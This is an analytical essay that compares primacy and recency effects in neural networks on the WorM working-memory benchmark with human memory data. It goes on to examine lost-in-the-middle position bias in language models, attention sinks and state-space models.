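### How close is the match?

To put a number on the resemblance, Sikarwar and Zhang define a slope difference score:

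A = |(model slope − human slope) / human slope|

For serial recall, WorM divides the curve at its lowest point and fits a straight line to each part. The first line gives the primacy slope and the second gives the recency slope. A score of 0 means the model's line is exactly as steep as the human one.

Other scores are harder to interpret, because the same score can mean no primacy or twice the human amount. If human accuracy falls by 4 percentage points per position, the human slope is −0.04. A model with a flat curve then scores |(0 + 0.04) / −0.04| = 1, and a model whose accuracy falls by 8 points per position also scores |(−0.08 + 0.04) / −0.04| = 1.

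The last column of the table is a second score, which Sikarwar and Zhang define with the same formula but with average accuracies in place of slopes. (In their worked example for another task, they compare slopes of those averages, so its exact meaning here is uncertain.)

| Model | Primacy score | Recency score | List-length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-96 | 3.30 | 1.16 | .692 |
| RNN-256 | 3.26 | 1.18 | .697 |
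| RNN-1024 | 3.11 | 1.14 | .705 |
| GRU-96 | 8.11 | 1.45 | .467 |
| GRU-256 | 6.75 | 1.33 | .387 |
| GRU-1024 | 6.86 | 1.28 | .400 |
| LSTM-96 | 3.36 | 1.13 | .696 |
| LSTM-256 | 6.46 | 1.38 | .348 |
| LSTM-1024 | 6.54 | 1.33 | .364 |
| Transformer-96 | 3.31 | 1.17 | .693 |
| Transformer-256 | 3.29 | 1.12 | .693 |
| Transformer-1024 | 3.48 | 1.10 | .693 |

The primacy scores run from about 3 to 8, so the LSTMs and GRUs match people in the shape of the curve but not in the size of the effect. A score above 1 means that the model's slope is either more than twice the human slope or in the opposite direction. An opposite slope is unlikely, because the primacy part of the curve always ends at its lowest point. Taken at face value, the scores mean that LSTM-256's primacy slope is about 7.5 times as steep as the human one, and its recency slope about 2.4 times as steep.

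A ratio of seven and a half is hard to believe. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points, so human accuracy over the same positions must have fallen by less than 20 points. Such a small drop fits poorly with the markedly bowed curves Avons describes.

Dividing by the human slope may be responsible. When people make few errors, as they do on short lists, their slope is close to zero and small differences produce large scores. With a human slope of −0.01 and a model slope of −0.05, the score is 4. With slopes of −0.10 and −0.14, the gap is the same but the score is only 0.4. Sikarwar and Zhang don't explain how they combined the different list lengths. If they averaged the scores, a few short lists could account for most of the total.

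The transformers' primacy scores, about 3.3 to 3.5, are also odd. They are closer to the human score than LSTM-256's is, yet Sikarwar and Zhang report that the transformers had no primacy effect, and a flat curve should score about 1.

Seven models have almost the same list-length score in the last column, between .692 and .705. They are the three plain recurrent networks, LSTM-96 and the three transformers, whose scores agree to three decimals. The same seven have the lowest primacy scores. If each had learned the task to some degree, models so different in design and size would probably have had more varied list-length scores. Their close agreement suggests that none of them learned the task and all were guessing among the patterns on display.

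If that is right, a low primacy score in this table marks the models that failed, and the transformers' flat curves are not evidence about attention, because a model that guesses shows no serial-position effect, whatever its memory is like. Transformers do show primacy and recency in some other settings. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) had the opposite problem. Its transformer solved the recognition task perfectly, so there were no errors to plot against position, and the paper left it out of the main results.

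The significance tests don't help to separate the models. Sikarwar and Zhang compared every score with that of a chance model, and all the scores, including the transformers', differ from it at p < .01. Their standard errors reflect variation across test trials, not across repeated training runs, so it is uncertain whether LSTM-96 would fail again and GRU-96 succeed again if they were trained from a different random starting point.

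In the table, increasing the hidden units from 256 to 1,024 brought neither the GRU nor the LSTM closer to the human results on the list-length score. Nine patterns contain roughly 300 bits of information, less than a tenth of what a state of 256 numbers could in principle hold. Limited capacity therefore probably does not explain LSTM-256's errors.

### Why is the first pattern easiest?

Sikarwar and Zhang hypothesized that the first pattern sets a main direction for the network's state, and that each later pattern is stored in a way that partly aligns with that direction. The network would then forget the first pattern less than the others.

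They tested this on LSTM-256 with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two states point in the same direction:

cos(h₁, hₙ) = (h₁ · hₙ) / (|h₁| |hₙ|)

The value is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The researchers reasoned that if the first pattern steers the rest, the state after pattern 1 should resemble later states more than the state after pattern 2 does. Averaged over all trials, it did not, so they concluded that the hypothesis was wrong.

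A memory can store the first pattern more strongly than the others and still fail this test. Suppose a memory adds up its patterns but stores the first one twice as strongly. With three unrelated patterns a, b and c of length 1, the states are h₁ = 2a, h₂ = 2a + b and h₃ = 2a + b + c. The similarity to h₃ is .82 for h₁ and .91 for h₂, which is closer because it already contains two of the three patterns in h₃. Even if the first pattern were ten times as strong, h₂ would still be slightly closer. The result therefore contradicts Sikarwar and Zhang's prediction, but it doesn't rule out that the first pattern has extra influence on the state.

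Interfering with the state is a more direct approach. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) disrupted particular channels in a state-space model, and the model's primacy effect shrank significantly.

Part of the curve may come from edge effects, which require no special storage. Hurlstone describes these as arising because an item at either end of a list has fewer places to move to. If each neighbouring pair of patterns swaps places 10% of the time, the first and last patterns are wrong about 10% of the time and those in the middle about 20%. But edge effects alone would produce equal primacy and recency, and LSTM-256 showed more primacy than recency.

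Output interference could explain the difference. Many models of human serial recall assume that recalling one item disturbs memory for the items not yet recalled. In WorM, only new patterns come between the first pattern and its test, whereas only recall steps come between the last pattern and its test. If recall steps disturb the network's state more than new patterns do, the early patterns have an advantage. A primacy gradient would also favor the early patterns. Testing the patterns in random order could distinguish the two explanations, but WorM always tests them from first to last.

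Human and network primacy may also differ in size because people go through one trial after another, while a WorM network processes each trial as a separate sequence. In *Serial Position Effects in Short-term Visual Memory*, Hay, Smyth and colleagues used SIMPLE, a mathematical model that treats items as easy to confuse if they are close together in time relative to how long ago they appeared. In one calculation, the chances of retrieving five items, in order of presentation, were .31, .29, .28, .30 and .38. The first item has an advantage over the second and third only because nothing precedes it. When Hay and colleagues let items from the previous trial interfere as well, the primacy effect became noticeably smaller. These simulations were of recognition, though, so they may not apply directly to serial recall.

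Recognition is also a harder test of whether networks match people. When Avons showed people a pattern from the list next to a new one and asked which they had seen, he found no primacy or recency. In another experiment, he presented five patterns and chose at random whether to test order or recognition, so that people could not prepare for a particular test. The serial-position curves for the two tests still differed. The bowed curve in people therefore seems to depend on having to report order. Hay and colleagues likewise say that visual recognition usually shows no primacy and an advantage for the last item only.

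WorM includes a version of Avons's recognition task, in which the network chooses between an old and a new pattern for each list position in turn. Sikarwar and Zhang report that accuracy was highest for the first pattern and then slowly declined, both in the networks and in people. Their human data come from Avons's 1998 article, whose abstract reports no such primacy effect. If Avons's conclusion is correct, the networks have a primacy effect in a task where people have none, and their resemblance to people in serial recall may have a different cause.

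## The WorM benchmark: set size, cognitive load and retention interval

WorM also compares people and networks on set size, distraction and delay. On these tasks, many of the networks are either almost perfect or close to guessing. Networks at either extreme produce a flat curve, so a network's curve is hard to interpret without knowing its overall accuracy.

### Set size in memory updating

In WorM's updating task, the first image shows one to eight green squares arranged in a circle. Each square contains a red marker in one of nine positions, as on a noughts-and-crosses board. Eight arrows then appear one at a time, going clockwise from square to square, and each shows which way to move the marker in that square. With two squares, for example, each gets four arrows. If the first marker starts in the centre and its arrows point up, left, down and right, it ends back in the centre. Finally,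 the squares light up in random order, and the network has to give the current position of each marker.

People become less accurate as the number of squares grows, and Sikarwar and Zhang report the same steady decline in the recurrent networks. Transformer-96, the smallest transformer, initially became more accurate as the number of squares grew, and with eight squares it was more accurate than RNN-256, a plain recurrent network with a larger state.

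The table below gives the slope score, where 0 means accuracy changes at the human rate and 1 usually means accuracy stays flat. The average score applies the same formula to mean accuracy. The last column is estimated from the average score.

| Model | Slope score | Average score | Estimated mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-96 | .347 | .680 | 28% |
| RNN-256 | 1.059 | .396 | 52% |
| RNN-1024 | .006 | .310 | 59% |
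| GRU-96 | 1.001 | .160 | 100% |
| GRU-256 | 1.001 | .160 | 100% |
| GRU-1024 | 1.000 | .161 | 100% |
| LSTM-96 | .985 | .159 | 100% |
| LSTM-256 | .993 | .160 | 100% |
| LSTM-1024 | .999 | .161 | 100% |
| Transformer-96 | 1.049 | .155 | 99% |
| Transformer-256 | 1.000 | .161 | 100% |
| Transformer-1024 | 1.255 | .133 | 98% |

The estimate starts from seven models whose average scores fall between .159 and .161. Such close agreement suggested guessing in serial recall, but here it suggests that all seven reached the same ceiling. If that ceiling is 100% accuracy, the human average H satisfies (1 − H)/H = .161, so H is about 86%. Each model's average accuracy can then be calculated from its score. The plain recurrent networks must be less accurate than people, because their scores would otherwise require accuracies above 100%.

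RNN-1024's accuracy falls with each added square at almost exactly the human rate, but its average accuracy is about 27 percentage points lower. The match in slope may also be a coincidence. Accuracy stays flat across set sizes both for a network that guesses and for one that has mastered the task. Between those stages it falls as squares are added, and its slope can happen to match the human one. RNN-256, with a somewhat lower average, declines about twice as steeply as people do. If more training brought RNN-1024 to 100% accuracy, its slope would be flat and it would lose its near-perfect slope score.

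The GRUs and LSTMs have already reached that point. The steepest decline in this group, LSTM-96's, is about 1.5% of the human slope. Sikarwar and Zhang's report of a steady decline may be literally true of these networks, but they do not have the human limit in any practical sense. That is unsurprising, because they only have to store the positions of eight markers, which amount to about 25 bits.

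The transformers' upward trend is small too. Transformer-96's accuracy rises at about 5% of the rate at which human accuracy falls, and transformer-1024's at about 25%. The design of the task could explain the rise. There are always eight arrows, so with one square the model has to combine eight moves, while with eight squares it has to apply only one move to each marker. A recurrent network can update a marker whenever an arrow arrives, but a transformer with only two layers may be less able to combine eight separate arrows when the question comes.

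Training also favours the larger set sizes. Each trial requires one answer per square, so if all set sizes are equally common, 22% of the answers the network trains on come from eight-square trials and only 3% from one-square trials. Varying the number of arrows per square separately from the number of squares, and balancing the training answers across set sizes, would test both explanations.

### Set size in change detection

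WorM's version of change detection uses displays of bars, and one bar in the second display may have a new colour, orientation or size, or may have gained or lost a gap. According to Luria and Vogel (2011), people are typically very accurate with up to three or four items and get worse as more are added. The WorM networks reached 100% accuracy at every set size.

Eleven of the twelve models have the same average score, .110, which implies a human average of about 90%. The exception is RNN-1024, at roughly 76%. Sikarwar and Zhang's conference abstract describes the human results as an upper bound, but most of the networks exceeded them in both change detection and updating.

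Sikarwar and Zhang suspect overfitting and recommend repeating the comparison with less training data. But an overfitted model normally does worse on new examples than on its training examples, and these networks were perfect on displays they had not trained on. A simpler explanation is that the task is easy for them. The image encoder receives exact pixel values for the whole display, and a single comparison with the second display is enough to find a difference.

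People may fail at this task for reasons other than memory. Moreland (2021) notes that researchers have variously attributed set-size effects in change detection to perception, memory and decision. A review of capacity limits by Oberauer and colleagues cites experiments that found the usual limit of two or three objects even with no delay, so forgetting during the delay cannot explain the whole human limit. A network that lacks the limit might have a better memory than people, or it might just take in the display more completely.

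Sikarwar and Zhang also compared displays in which different features could change. People and networks each did about equally well in every condition. Sikarwar and Zhang conclude that memory capacity does not depend on which features an item has or how many. The networks' equal performance follows automatically from their 100% scores. The human evidence is also less uniform than WorM's data suggest. Oberauer and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on both the number of items and their complexity, for visual as well as verbal material.

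A stricter test would be whether networks, like people, remember a mixed set of items better than a uniform one. People remember four objects better if they need the colours of two and the orientations of the other two than if they need four colours or four orientations. They also recall a list of letters followed by digits better than an equally long list of letters. A network with a general shortage of storage would not necessarily show this advantage, but one whose memories interfere with similar memories might. The task would have to be hard enough for the network to make errors.

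Sikarwar and Zhang made the task harder by replacing the grey images in the delay with noise, images in which every pixel had a random colour. They then trained and tested LSTM-96 on the new version. The network had solved the original task completely, but it failed to learn this one.

A grey image shown during the delay is the same every time, so the network can learn one fixed response that leaves its state intact. A noise image contains 3,072 new random numbers at each step, and the network has to learn to keep all of them from disturbing what it has stored. An LSTM can in principle do this by keeping its gates nearly closed until the test display appears.

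LSTM-96's complete failure differs from the effect of distraction on people, who usually remember less but still understand the task. The model may never have learned that the first display mattered, because noise throughout training obscured the connection between that display and the correct answer. Training it with grey delays and then gradually adding noise could show whether it failed to learn the task or failed to remember the display. Sikarwar and Zhang report this test only for the smallest LSTM, so the result doesn't show whether a larger one could do the task.

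### Blank delays in item recognition

Networks and people both seem to do well when the delay is blank. In WorM's item-recognition task, the network sees four, six, eight or ten grid patterns, followed by zero to six blank images. It then sees two patterns side by side and has to choose the one that was in the list. Each blank image corresponds to one second in the human experiment.

Sikarwar and Zhang compared delays of 0 and 5 steps and found little difference in accuracy in either people or networks. They also found no significant difference when they tested LSTM-1024 at delays of 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6 steps. They conclude that short retention intervals have minimal effects, and add that longer ones might have larger effects.

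The human data come from Kerr, Avons and Ward (1999), *The effect of retention interval on serial position curves for item recognition*. Across nine experiments, people studied four new items, either patterns or faces, and took a recognition test immediately or after a delay. After the delay, they were worse at recognising the final item. This decline is easy to miss in an average. If accuracy falls by 8 percentage points for the last item and stays the same for the other three, the average falls by only 2.

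Kerr, Ward and Avons (1998), in *Response bias in visual serial order memory*, describe a recency-to-primacy shift, in which a longer delay weakens the recency effect and strengthens the primacy effect. The 1999 experiments supported the weaker recency effect, but the increase in primacy appeared in one experiment and then failed to replicate. On WorM, Sikarwar and Zhang report a slightly stronger recency effect after five steps than after none, which is the opposite of how delay affects recency in people.

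Even if delay had no effect on people, finding no effect in a network would be weak evidence that the two work alike, because decay, interference and perfect storage all predict roughly flat performance over such a short range of delays. For example, a network that retained 99% of a stored value at each step would still have 94% after six steps, and the small loss might never change an answer.

Training makes a flat line even more likely, because it rewarded the networks for answering correctly at each of the delays that Sikarwar and Zhang later tested. Testing the networks at a delay of 20 or 50 steps, without further training, would show more about how well they retain information over time.

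Small effects could also have gone unnoticed. There were 9,600 test trials, or about 1,920 per delay if the conditions were equally common. For a network with 75% accuracy, a difference of less than about 3 percentage points between two delays would usually not be statistically significant.

Some of the networks may also have been unable to show any effect. The two smaller transformers have average scores of .446 and .441. Because the score drops the sign, they could have been far worse than people or far better, but the other scores fit better with the second reading. If the transformers were at 100%, people averaged about 69%, and a network that guessed between the two patterns would score about .28. Five other models, including all three plain recurrent networks, score between .245 and .272. The two transformers therefore probably solved the task, while these five models hardly learned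 it. A longer delay cannot lower the accuracy of a model that is guessing, and it would have to degrade a near-perfect model's memory considerably before the model made errors.

### Telling similar patterns apart

WorM's serial recognition task also tests how much detail the networks retain, because the new pattern in each pair differs from the old one in 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of its 36 cells. People and networks both did better when more cells differed, and both were well above chance even when only two did.

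Sikarwar and Zhang take this as evidence that people and networks memorise fine details of complex patterns, but the results require less memory than that. Suppose a system remembered only ten of a pattern's 36 cells, chosen at random, and guessed whenever none of those ten differed in the second pattern. It would still be correct on about 74% of trials when the patterns differed by two cells and about 99% when they differed by ten. Almost any partial record of a pattern would produce the same trend, so the trend is weak evidence that people and networks store patterns alike.

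The slopes across list positions distinguish the models better. LSTM-256 scores .097 and GRU-96 scores .150, so their accuracy declines from the first position onwards at close to the human rate in WorM's data. The plain recurrent networks and transformers score between .92 and 1.38, as flat or nearly flat curves would. LSTM-256's score is among the closest matches in the benchmark, although the same network's primacy slope in serial recall appeared to be more than seven times too steep.

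The human side of that match is doubtful, however, because people usually show no primacy in visual recognition, as Avons, and Hay and colleagues, reported. In *Serial position curves in short‐term memory*, Ward, Avons and Melling (2005) also found no primacy and limited recency for unfamiliar faces and spoken nonwords when people chose between two items.

Test order may explain some of the disagreement. When a single test follows the list, the delay between study and test is shortest for the last pattern, which favours recency. In WorM's serial recognition and serial recall tasks, the delay is the same for every pattern, so the last one does not have that advantage.

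### Distractors in complex span

WorM's complex span task has two kinds of item to remember, grid patterns (visual) and the directions in which a ball moves (spatial). It presents 0, 1, 3 or 5 distractors after each item. For visual distractors, the network judges whether a panel is red or blue, and for spatial ones, whether a pattern is symmetrical.

The human results come from *Visual and Spatial Working Memory Are Not That Dissociated After All* (Vergauwe, Barrouillet and Camos, 2009). In the first experiment, students studied series of two to six items, each followed by 8.5 seconds in which they had to make three, five or seven judgements. The table shows the average percentage of items they recalled in the correct position.

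| Items to remember | Judgements between items | 3 judgements | 5 judgements | 7 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball movements | Symmetry | 73 | 67 | 60 |
| Ball movements | Colour | 77 | 71 | 60 |
| Visual patterns | Colour | 69 | 56 | 52 |
| Visual patterns | Whether a line fits a gap | 68 | 58 | 43 |

More judgements reduced recall in all four combinations. Whether the judgements were visual or spatial made no significant difference. Vergauwe and colleagues had expected this because they theorised that people use one general supply of attention both to make judgements and to refresh fading memories. They define cognitive load as the share of time that the judgements occupy. When people remembering ball movements made three colour judgements, the judgements took 2.3 of the 8.5 seconds, a load of 27%. Seven judgements took 3.4 seconds, a load of 40%, and left less time for refreshing.

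Sikarwar and Zhang's main example, LSTM-1024, did worse with more distractors only when the distractors were spatial. They suggest that the symmetry task imposes a higher load than the colour task. This is plausible, because the network only needs to register whether a coloured panel is red or blue, but has to use the whole pattern to judge symmetry.

Similarity between the distractors and the remembered items could also contribute. Vergauwe and colleagues paired visual patterns with the line-and-gap task instead of symmetry judgements, because the patterns and the symmetry displays were both black-and-white grids and might interfere for that reason alone. WorM does pair visual patterns with symmetry judgements. Similarity is unlikely to be the only reason, however, because it cannot easily explain why symmetry judgements would also impair memory for ball movements.

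Most of the networks did the task too badly for a detailed comparison. Sikarwar and Zhang note that almost all of them failed, even with 1,024 hidden units. Seven of the twelve have average scores between .708 and .773, so they recalled only about a quarter as much as people did. If the human average is the 63% in Vergauwe and colleagues' table, these seven recalled between 14% and 18%, where chance is 4%. LSTM-1024 did better, at about 41%. The smallest transformer came closest to the human average and the largest was furthest from it, so being larger did not reliably help.

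The slope scores are also hard to use because nearly all of them are above .99, even that of LSTM-1024, which lost accuracy with spatial distractors. The scale used for the human slope may be responsible. Vergauwe and colleagues plotted recall against the share of time occupied, so a loss of 17 percentage points between loads of .27 and .40 gives a slope of about −130. A network that lost one percentage point per distractor would have a slope of −1. Comparing these two slopes gives a score of .99, and almost any network would look flat next to the human data. Sikarwar and Zhang do not specify which scale they used for the human slope, so this explanation is a guess.

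The number of distractors in WorM also differs from cognitive load as Vergauwe and colleagues define it. In their experiment, the total time was fixed, so each additional judgement reduced the free time. In WorM, every distractor adds a step, and there are no free steps between distractors. Five distractors therefore make the interval longer than one does, but the interval is completely filled in both cases.

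A further experiment by Vergauwe and colleagues shows why free time matters. They used the same five judgements in both conditions but allowed either 2 seconds or 1.2 seconds for each. At the faster pace, recall fell from 78% to 66% for ball movements and from 64% to 45% for visual patterns.

People might use the free time to remove distractors from memory rather than to refresh the items. *Modeling working memory* (Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2012) presents a neural network that involuntarily stores distractors along with the items it has to remember, and removes the distractors during the free time between them. On this account, forgetting comes from interference by the stored distractors.

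Inserting blank steps between the distractors would allow a closer comparison with either account. If a trained network recalled more after five distractors separated by blank steps than after five in a row, it would benefit from free time as humans do. If the blank steps made no difference, the distractors themselves would be causing the loss, and the network would have no process that restores its memories or removes interference.

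## How training tasks and architecture produce primacy and recency

WorM's transformers showed neither primacy nor recency, yet many large language models, which are also transformers, show both. To find out why, researchers have changed the training tasks, compared architectures, and disabled parts of trained networks.

### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave language models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They varied that passage's position in the input and measured how often each model answered correctly. The table shows the results for four models with 20 passages.

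| Place of the passage with the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the clearest U-shape. It did worse with the answer in the middle than with no passages at all, when it scored 56.1% relying only on what it had learned in training. Claude-1.3's best and worst positions differ by only about 4 percentage points, and LongChat-13B has a large primacy effect but little recency.

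Liu and colleagues likened the U-shape to the serial-position curve in human free recall, and found it surprising because attention can in principle reach any part of the input. But the tasks are quite different. In free recall, people must produce the words from memory without a cue, while the models still have every passage in their input and must find the one that answers a question. GPT-3.5-Turbo also shows more primacy than recency, whereas people recalling long lists show more recency.

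In a simpler test, the input was a list of up to 300 pairs of random strings, and the model had to return the partner of a requested string. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo's long-input version fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list. When the researchers put the requested string before the list as well as after it, that model got every answer right, including those for pairs in the middle. The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia questions.

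Later tests do not always show the U-shape. On *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), models mostly favoured recent text. With long inputs, they often did better on text in the middle than at the start. In *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks on words and paragraphs, but most models filled in a missing sentence best when it came from the middle.

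The surrounding text also affects how much a model's accuracy depends on position. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long input. When the rest of the input consisted of other problems with their solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash was 88 percentage points less accurate on a problem in the middle of a 64,000-token input than on one at the end. The newer GLM-5.1 had no such loss. But when the other problems had no solutions, GLM-5.1's accuracy fell from 100% to 64% with an input of only 8,000 tokens.

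In the five older models tested, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models may often have solved the wrong problem instead of losing track of the right one. The experiment never placed the target problem at the start, so it measures an advantage for the end but cannot reveal a U-shape.

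### Training on two memory tasks

Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to trace a position effect to a particular cause. In another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) therefore trained models from random starting weights only on memory tasks. They used the architectures of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B, and trained each for 25 passes over 100,000 lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns.

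In free recall, the model had to output all 64 words in any order. In running span, a cue at the end of the list gave a number n from 1 to 7, and the model had to output only the last n words. In a third condition, the model did both for each list, first reporting the last n words and then the whole list.

After training on free recall, all three models recalled the lists almost perfectly. They tended to start with the first word and continue in order. After training on running span, they showed a recency effect. After training on both tasks, the two GPT-2 models had a U-shaped recall curve when they recalled the whole list. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but it sometimes began at the start of the list and sometimes near the end.

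The researchers then tried a task closer to ordinary language-model training. The model saw 64 symbols, then a short stretch of the same sequence followed by blanks, and had to fill in the symbols that came next. The models did very well when they were tested on positions the researchers chose evenly or mostly from the end. When each list had one test of each kind, both GPT-2 models again produced a clear U-shape, and Llama produced a much weaker one.

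### Is the curve a rational adaptation?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the U-shape is a rational adaptation to two demands: using recent information and using information from anywhere in the input. They borrow the idea from research on human memory. Words in news articles and emails are more likely to reappear soon after their last use, so it makes sense for recent memories to be easy to retrieve. For primacy, they cite theoretical work in which starting from the beginning of a list is the best strategy when every item counts equally.

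The recency result follows the training task closely, perhaps too closely to reveal much about memory. In running span, the model must report the last word on every trial, the fourth from last on four trials in seven, and the seventh from last on one in seven. If the recall curve averages over all values of n, a model with perfect memory would produce a recency effect just by following the cue. In free recall, by contrast, people try to report the whole list and fail to recall many of the middle words.

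Primacy is harder to explain as an adaptation, because the free-recall training did not reward starting with the first word. The target answers were in random order, so a model that matched them perfectly would start with each of the 64 words about 1.6% of the time. But if a model always outputs its most probable word, it will start with the first word every time, even if that word is only slightly more probable than the rest. Going through the list in order might also help the model avoid omissions and repetitions, since it only has to find the word it just produced and output the next one.

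These models also lack the limits that make a strategy useful to people. Ward and colleagues' participants started recall with the first word mainly when lists were short. A model that recalls 64 words almost perfectly in order therefore resembles a person recalling about four words.

In the combined task, the model writes down some of the last words just before it recalls the whole list, so it could copy them from its own answer. Copying would produce a recency effect even if those words were no easier to retrieve from the original list. The symbol task makes this explanation less likely, because the model there never has to repeat a whole list after reporting its end. But in both tasks, the model gets extra practice on the last seven items, which could by itself make it recall them more accurately than the middle ones.

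If so, the U-shape may occur only in models that have partly learned the combined task. Llama learned it almost completely and had hardly any dip in accuracy. Training the GPT-2 models for longer would show whether their dip also disappears.

Training can reduce the dip in full-sized language models as well. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes further training of Mistral-7B on artificial questions about segments of about 128 tokens in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, to teach it that important information can be anywhere. The trained model had much less trouble with information in the middle. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), Hunyuan-A13B at first had the most difficulty predicting answers that lay 30% to 80% of the way through a long text, but it improved substantially there with more training on long texts. These results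 fit the adaptation account, but they do not prove that training caused the original weakness, because training could also be correcting a bias that comes from the architecture.

### Causal masking and attention sinks

In GPT-2 and Llama, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. This restriction, called causal masking, gives the first words an advantage because every later position can use them.

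To test whether reading a list in one direction causes primacy, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other architectures on free recall. The first, a recurrent network, also reads in one direction. It recalled the first words almost perfectly, usually started with them, and tended to move forward through the list. The second, T5, is a transformer whose encoder lets every word in the list use information from all the others, including later ones. T5 was about equally accurate at every position and about equally likely to start recall at any of them, as the randomly ordered training answers would suggest.

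The comparison supports a role for causal masking, but T5 also differs from GPT-2 in other ways, such as having separate parts for reading the list and writing the answer. A cleaner test would remove the mask from GPT-2 while it reads the list and change nothing else. Liu and colleagues also found that an encoder like T5's does not always prevent the U-shape. Flan-UL2 has such an encoder, and its accuracy varied by only 1.9 percentage points across positions when the input was no longer than those in its training, but it did worse in the middle of longer inputs.

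Attention sinks might explain why transformers favour the beginning of a sequence. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. In many heads, later positions give most of their attention to the first token, even if that token means very little. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so when a head has nothing useful to retrieve, the weight still has to go somewhere, and every position can attend to the first token.

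Salvatore and colleagues looked for attention heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, and disrupted the layers containing them. Free recall got worse throughout the list, especially at the start, while running span hardly changed. In the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost their U-shape. The effect on Llama is less certain, because the paper describes its free recall as worse near the beginning but later calls the effect negligible.

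Since the researchers disrupted whole layers, they may have damaged more than the sinks. Performance on running span might also hold up better because the task requires at most seven words from the end of the list. A test on GPT-2 Small partly addresses these concerns. Disrupting attention to the first token impaired recall of the whole list, whereas disrupting attention to a later position impaired recall only around that position. The sink therefore seems to help the model retrieve words from anywhere in the list, especially the first ones.

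### A U-shape before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that transformers have a U-shaped bias before they learn anything. In an untrained network, attention is spread almost evenly, so each position averages itself and everything before it. Take four tokens and two layers. After the first layer, position 1 contains only token 1, position 2 is half token 1, position 3 is a third token 1, and position 4 a quarter. In the second layer, position 4 averages these four results, so the share of token 1 is

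(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 52%

The same calculation gives 27% for token 2, 15% for token 3 and 6% for token 4, so there is primacy but no recency. But transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's result to the position's previous contents. If each layer keeps half of the old contents and takes the other half from the average, the four shares become 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%, which is a U-shape.

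Chowdhury derived a general formula for this effect and checked it in untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2 by measuring how strongly each input token influenced the final position. Qwen2's curve matched the prediction closely, with or without its usual method of representing position. After normal training, the curve still had a broad U-shape, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

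This bias does not fully explain the curve that Liu and colleagues found. In the calculation, only the last token gets an advantage, and the token just before it has the least influence. In the Wikipedia test, the question comes after the passages, so the final passage gets no benefit. Training must extend the advantage to earlier tokens, and Chowdhury reports that it does. He also cautions that influence is not the same as accuracy.

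Models with similar architectures can also have different curves. Among the Llama-2 models that Liu and colleagues tested, the one with 7 billion weights showed mainly recency, while those with 13 and 70 billion showed both primacy and recency. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) considers how a model represents position, along with masking and residual connections, and concludes that their interaction often, but not always, produces a U-shape. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) sets out extra conditions for the lost-in-the-middle effect, and explicitly does not claim that masking and residual connections always produce it.

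### State-space models

State-space models can show primacy without attention sinks. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita trained S4, an early state-space model, on lists of 64, 128 or 256 different integers. After each list, the model received a series of test integers, about half of them new, and had to classify each as on the list or not.

S4 recognised the first integers best and had no recency effect. It did worst on the last integers when the test came immediately after the list, whereas people's recency effect is strongest on an immediate test. An LSTM trained on the same task recognised integers from all positions about equally well. Like S4, it reads in one direction and was trained with all list positions tested equally, so these two conditions are not enough to produce primacy. Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network had to output the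 whole list, while Morita's LSTM only had to answer yes or no, which may be why only the recurrent network of Salvatore and colleagues showed primacy.

Morita traces S4's primacy to its step size, which controls how much the state changes with each new item. During training, most step sizes settled below about 0.03, and the model failed to learn when he kept them fixed. Small steps help a model remember early items, as a simplified version of the update shows:

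hₜ = (1 − Δ)hₜ₋₁ + Δxₜ

With a step size Δ of 0.2, an item from 100 steps ago has practically no weight. With a step size of 0.03, its weight is 0.0014. But the newest item then has a weight of 0.03, about 21 times as much, so this simple model would still favour recent items. S4's state is more complex, and Morita does not explain why S4's memory for the latest items is so poor.

Mamba does show both effects. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga and colleagues gave two Mamba language models lists of 8 to 128 short sentences, such as "Mike likes Sara", and then asked them to complete one from its opening words ("Mike likes"). Accuracy was highest for sentences at the beginning and end of the list. Unlike S4 in Morita's experiment, these models had already been trained on ordinary text, so the effects could come from training as well as architecture.

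Mamba stores information in parallel streams called channels. To find which channels kept the first sentence, the researchers measured how much of each channel's early state survived to the end of the list. They selected channels in which most of the stored numbers kept at least 70% of their original value. Over 64 sentences of four tokens each, that means losing no more than about 0.14% per token. Blocking these channels during the first sentence made the model recall that sentence much less often, while blocking the same number of random channels had little effect. This is good evidence that a small set of slow-changing channels supports primacy in Mamba.

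The recency effect has a simpler explanation. In most channels, each new token weakens the traces of earlier ones, so the traces of the last sentences have decayed least. When the researchers added random words between the list and the question, accuracy fell at every position, most of all near the end of the list. In people, a delay filled with another task also weakens recency but largely spares primacy.

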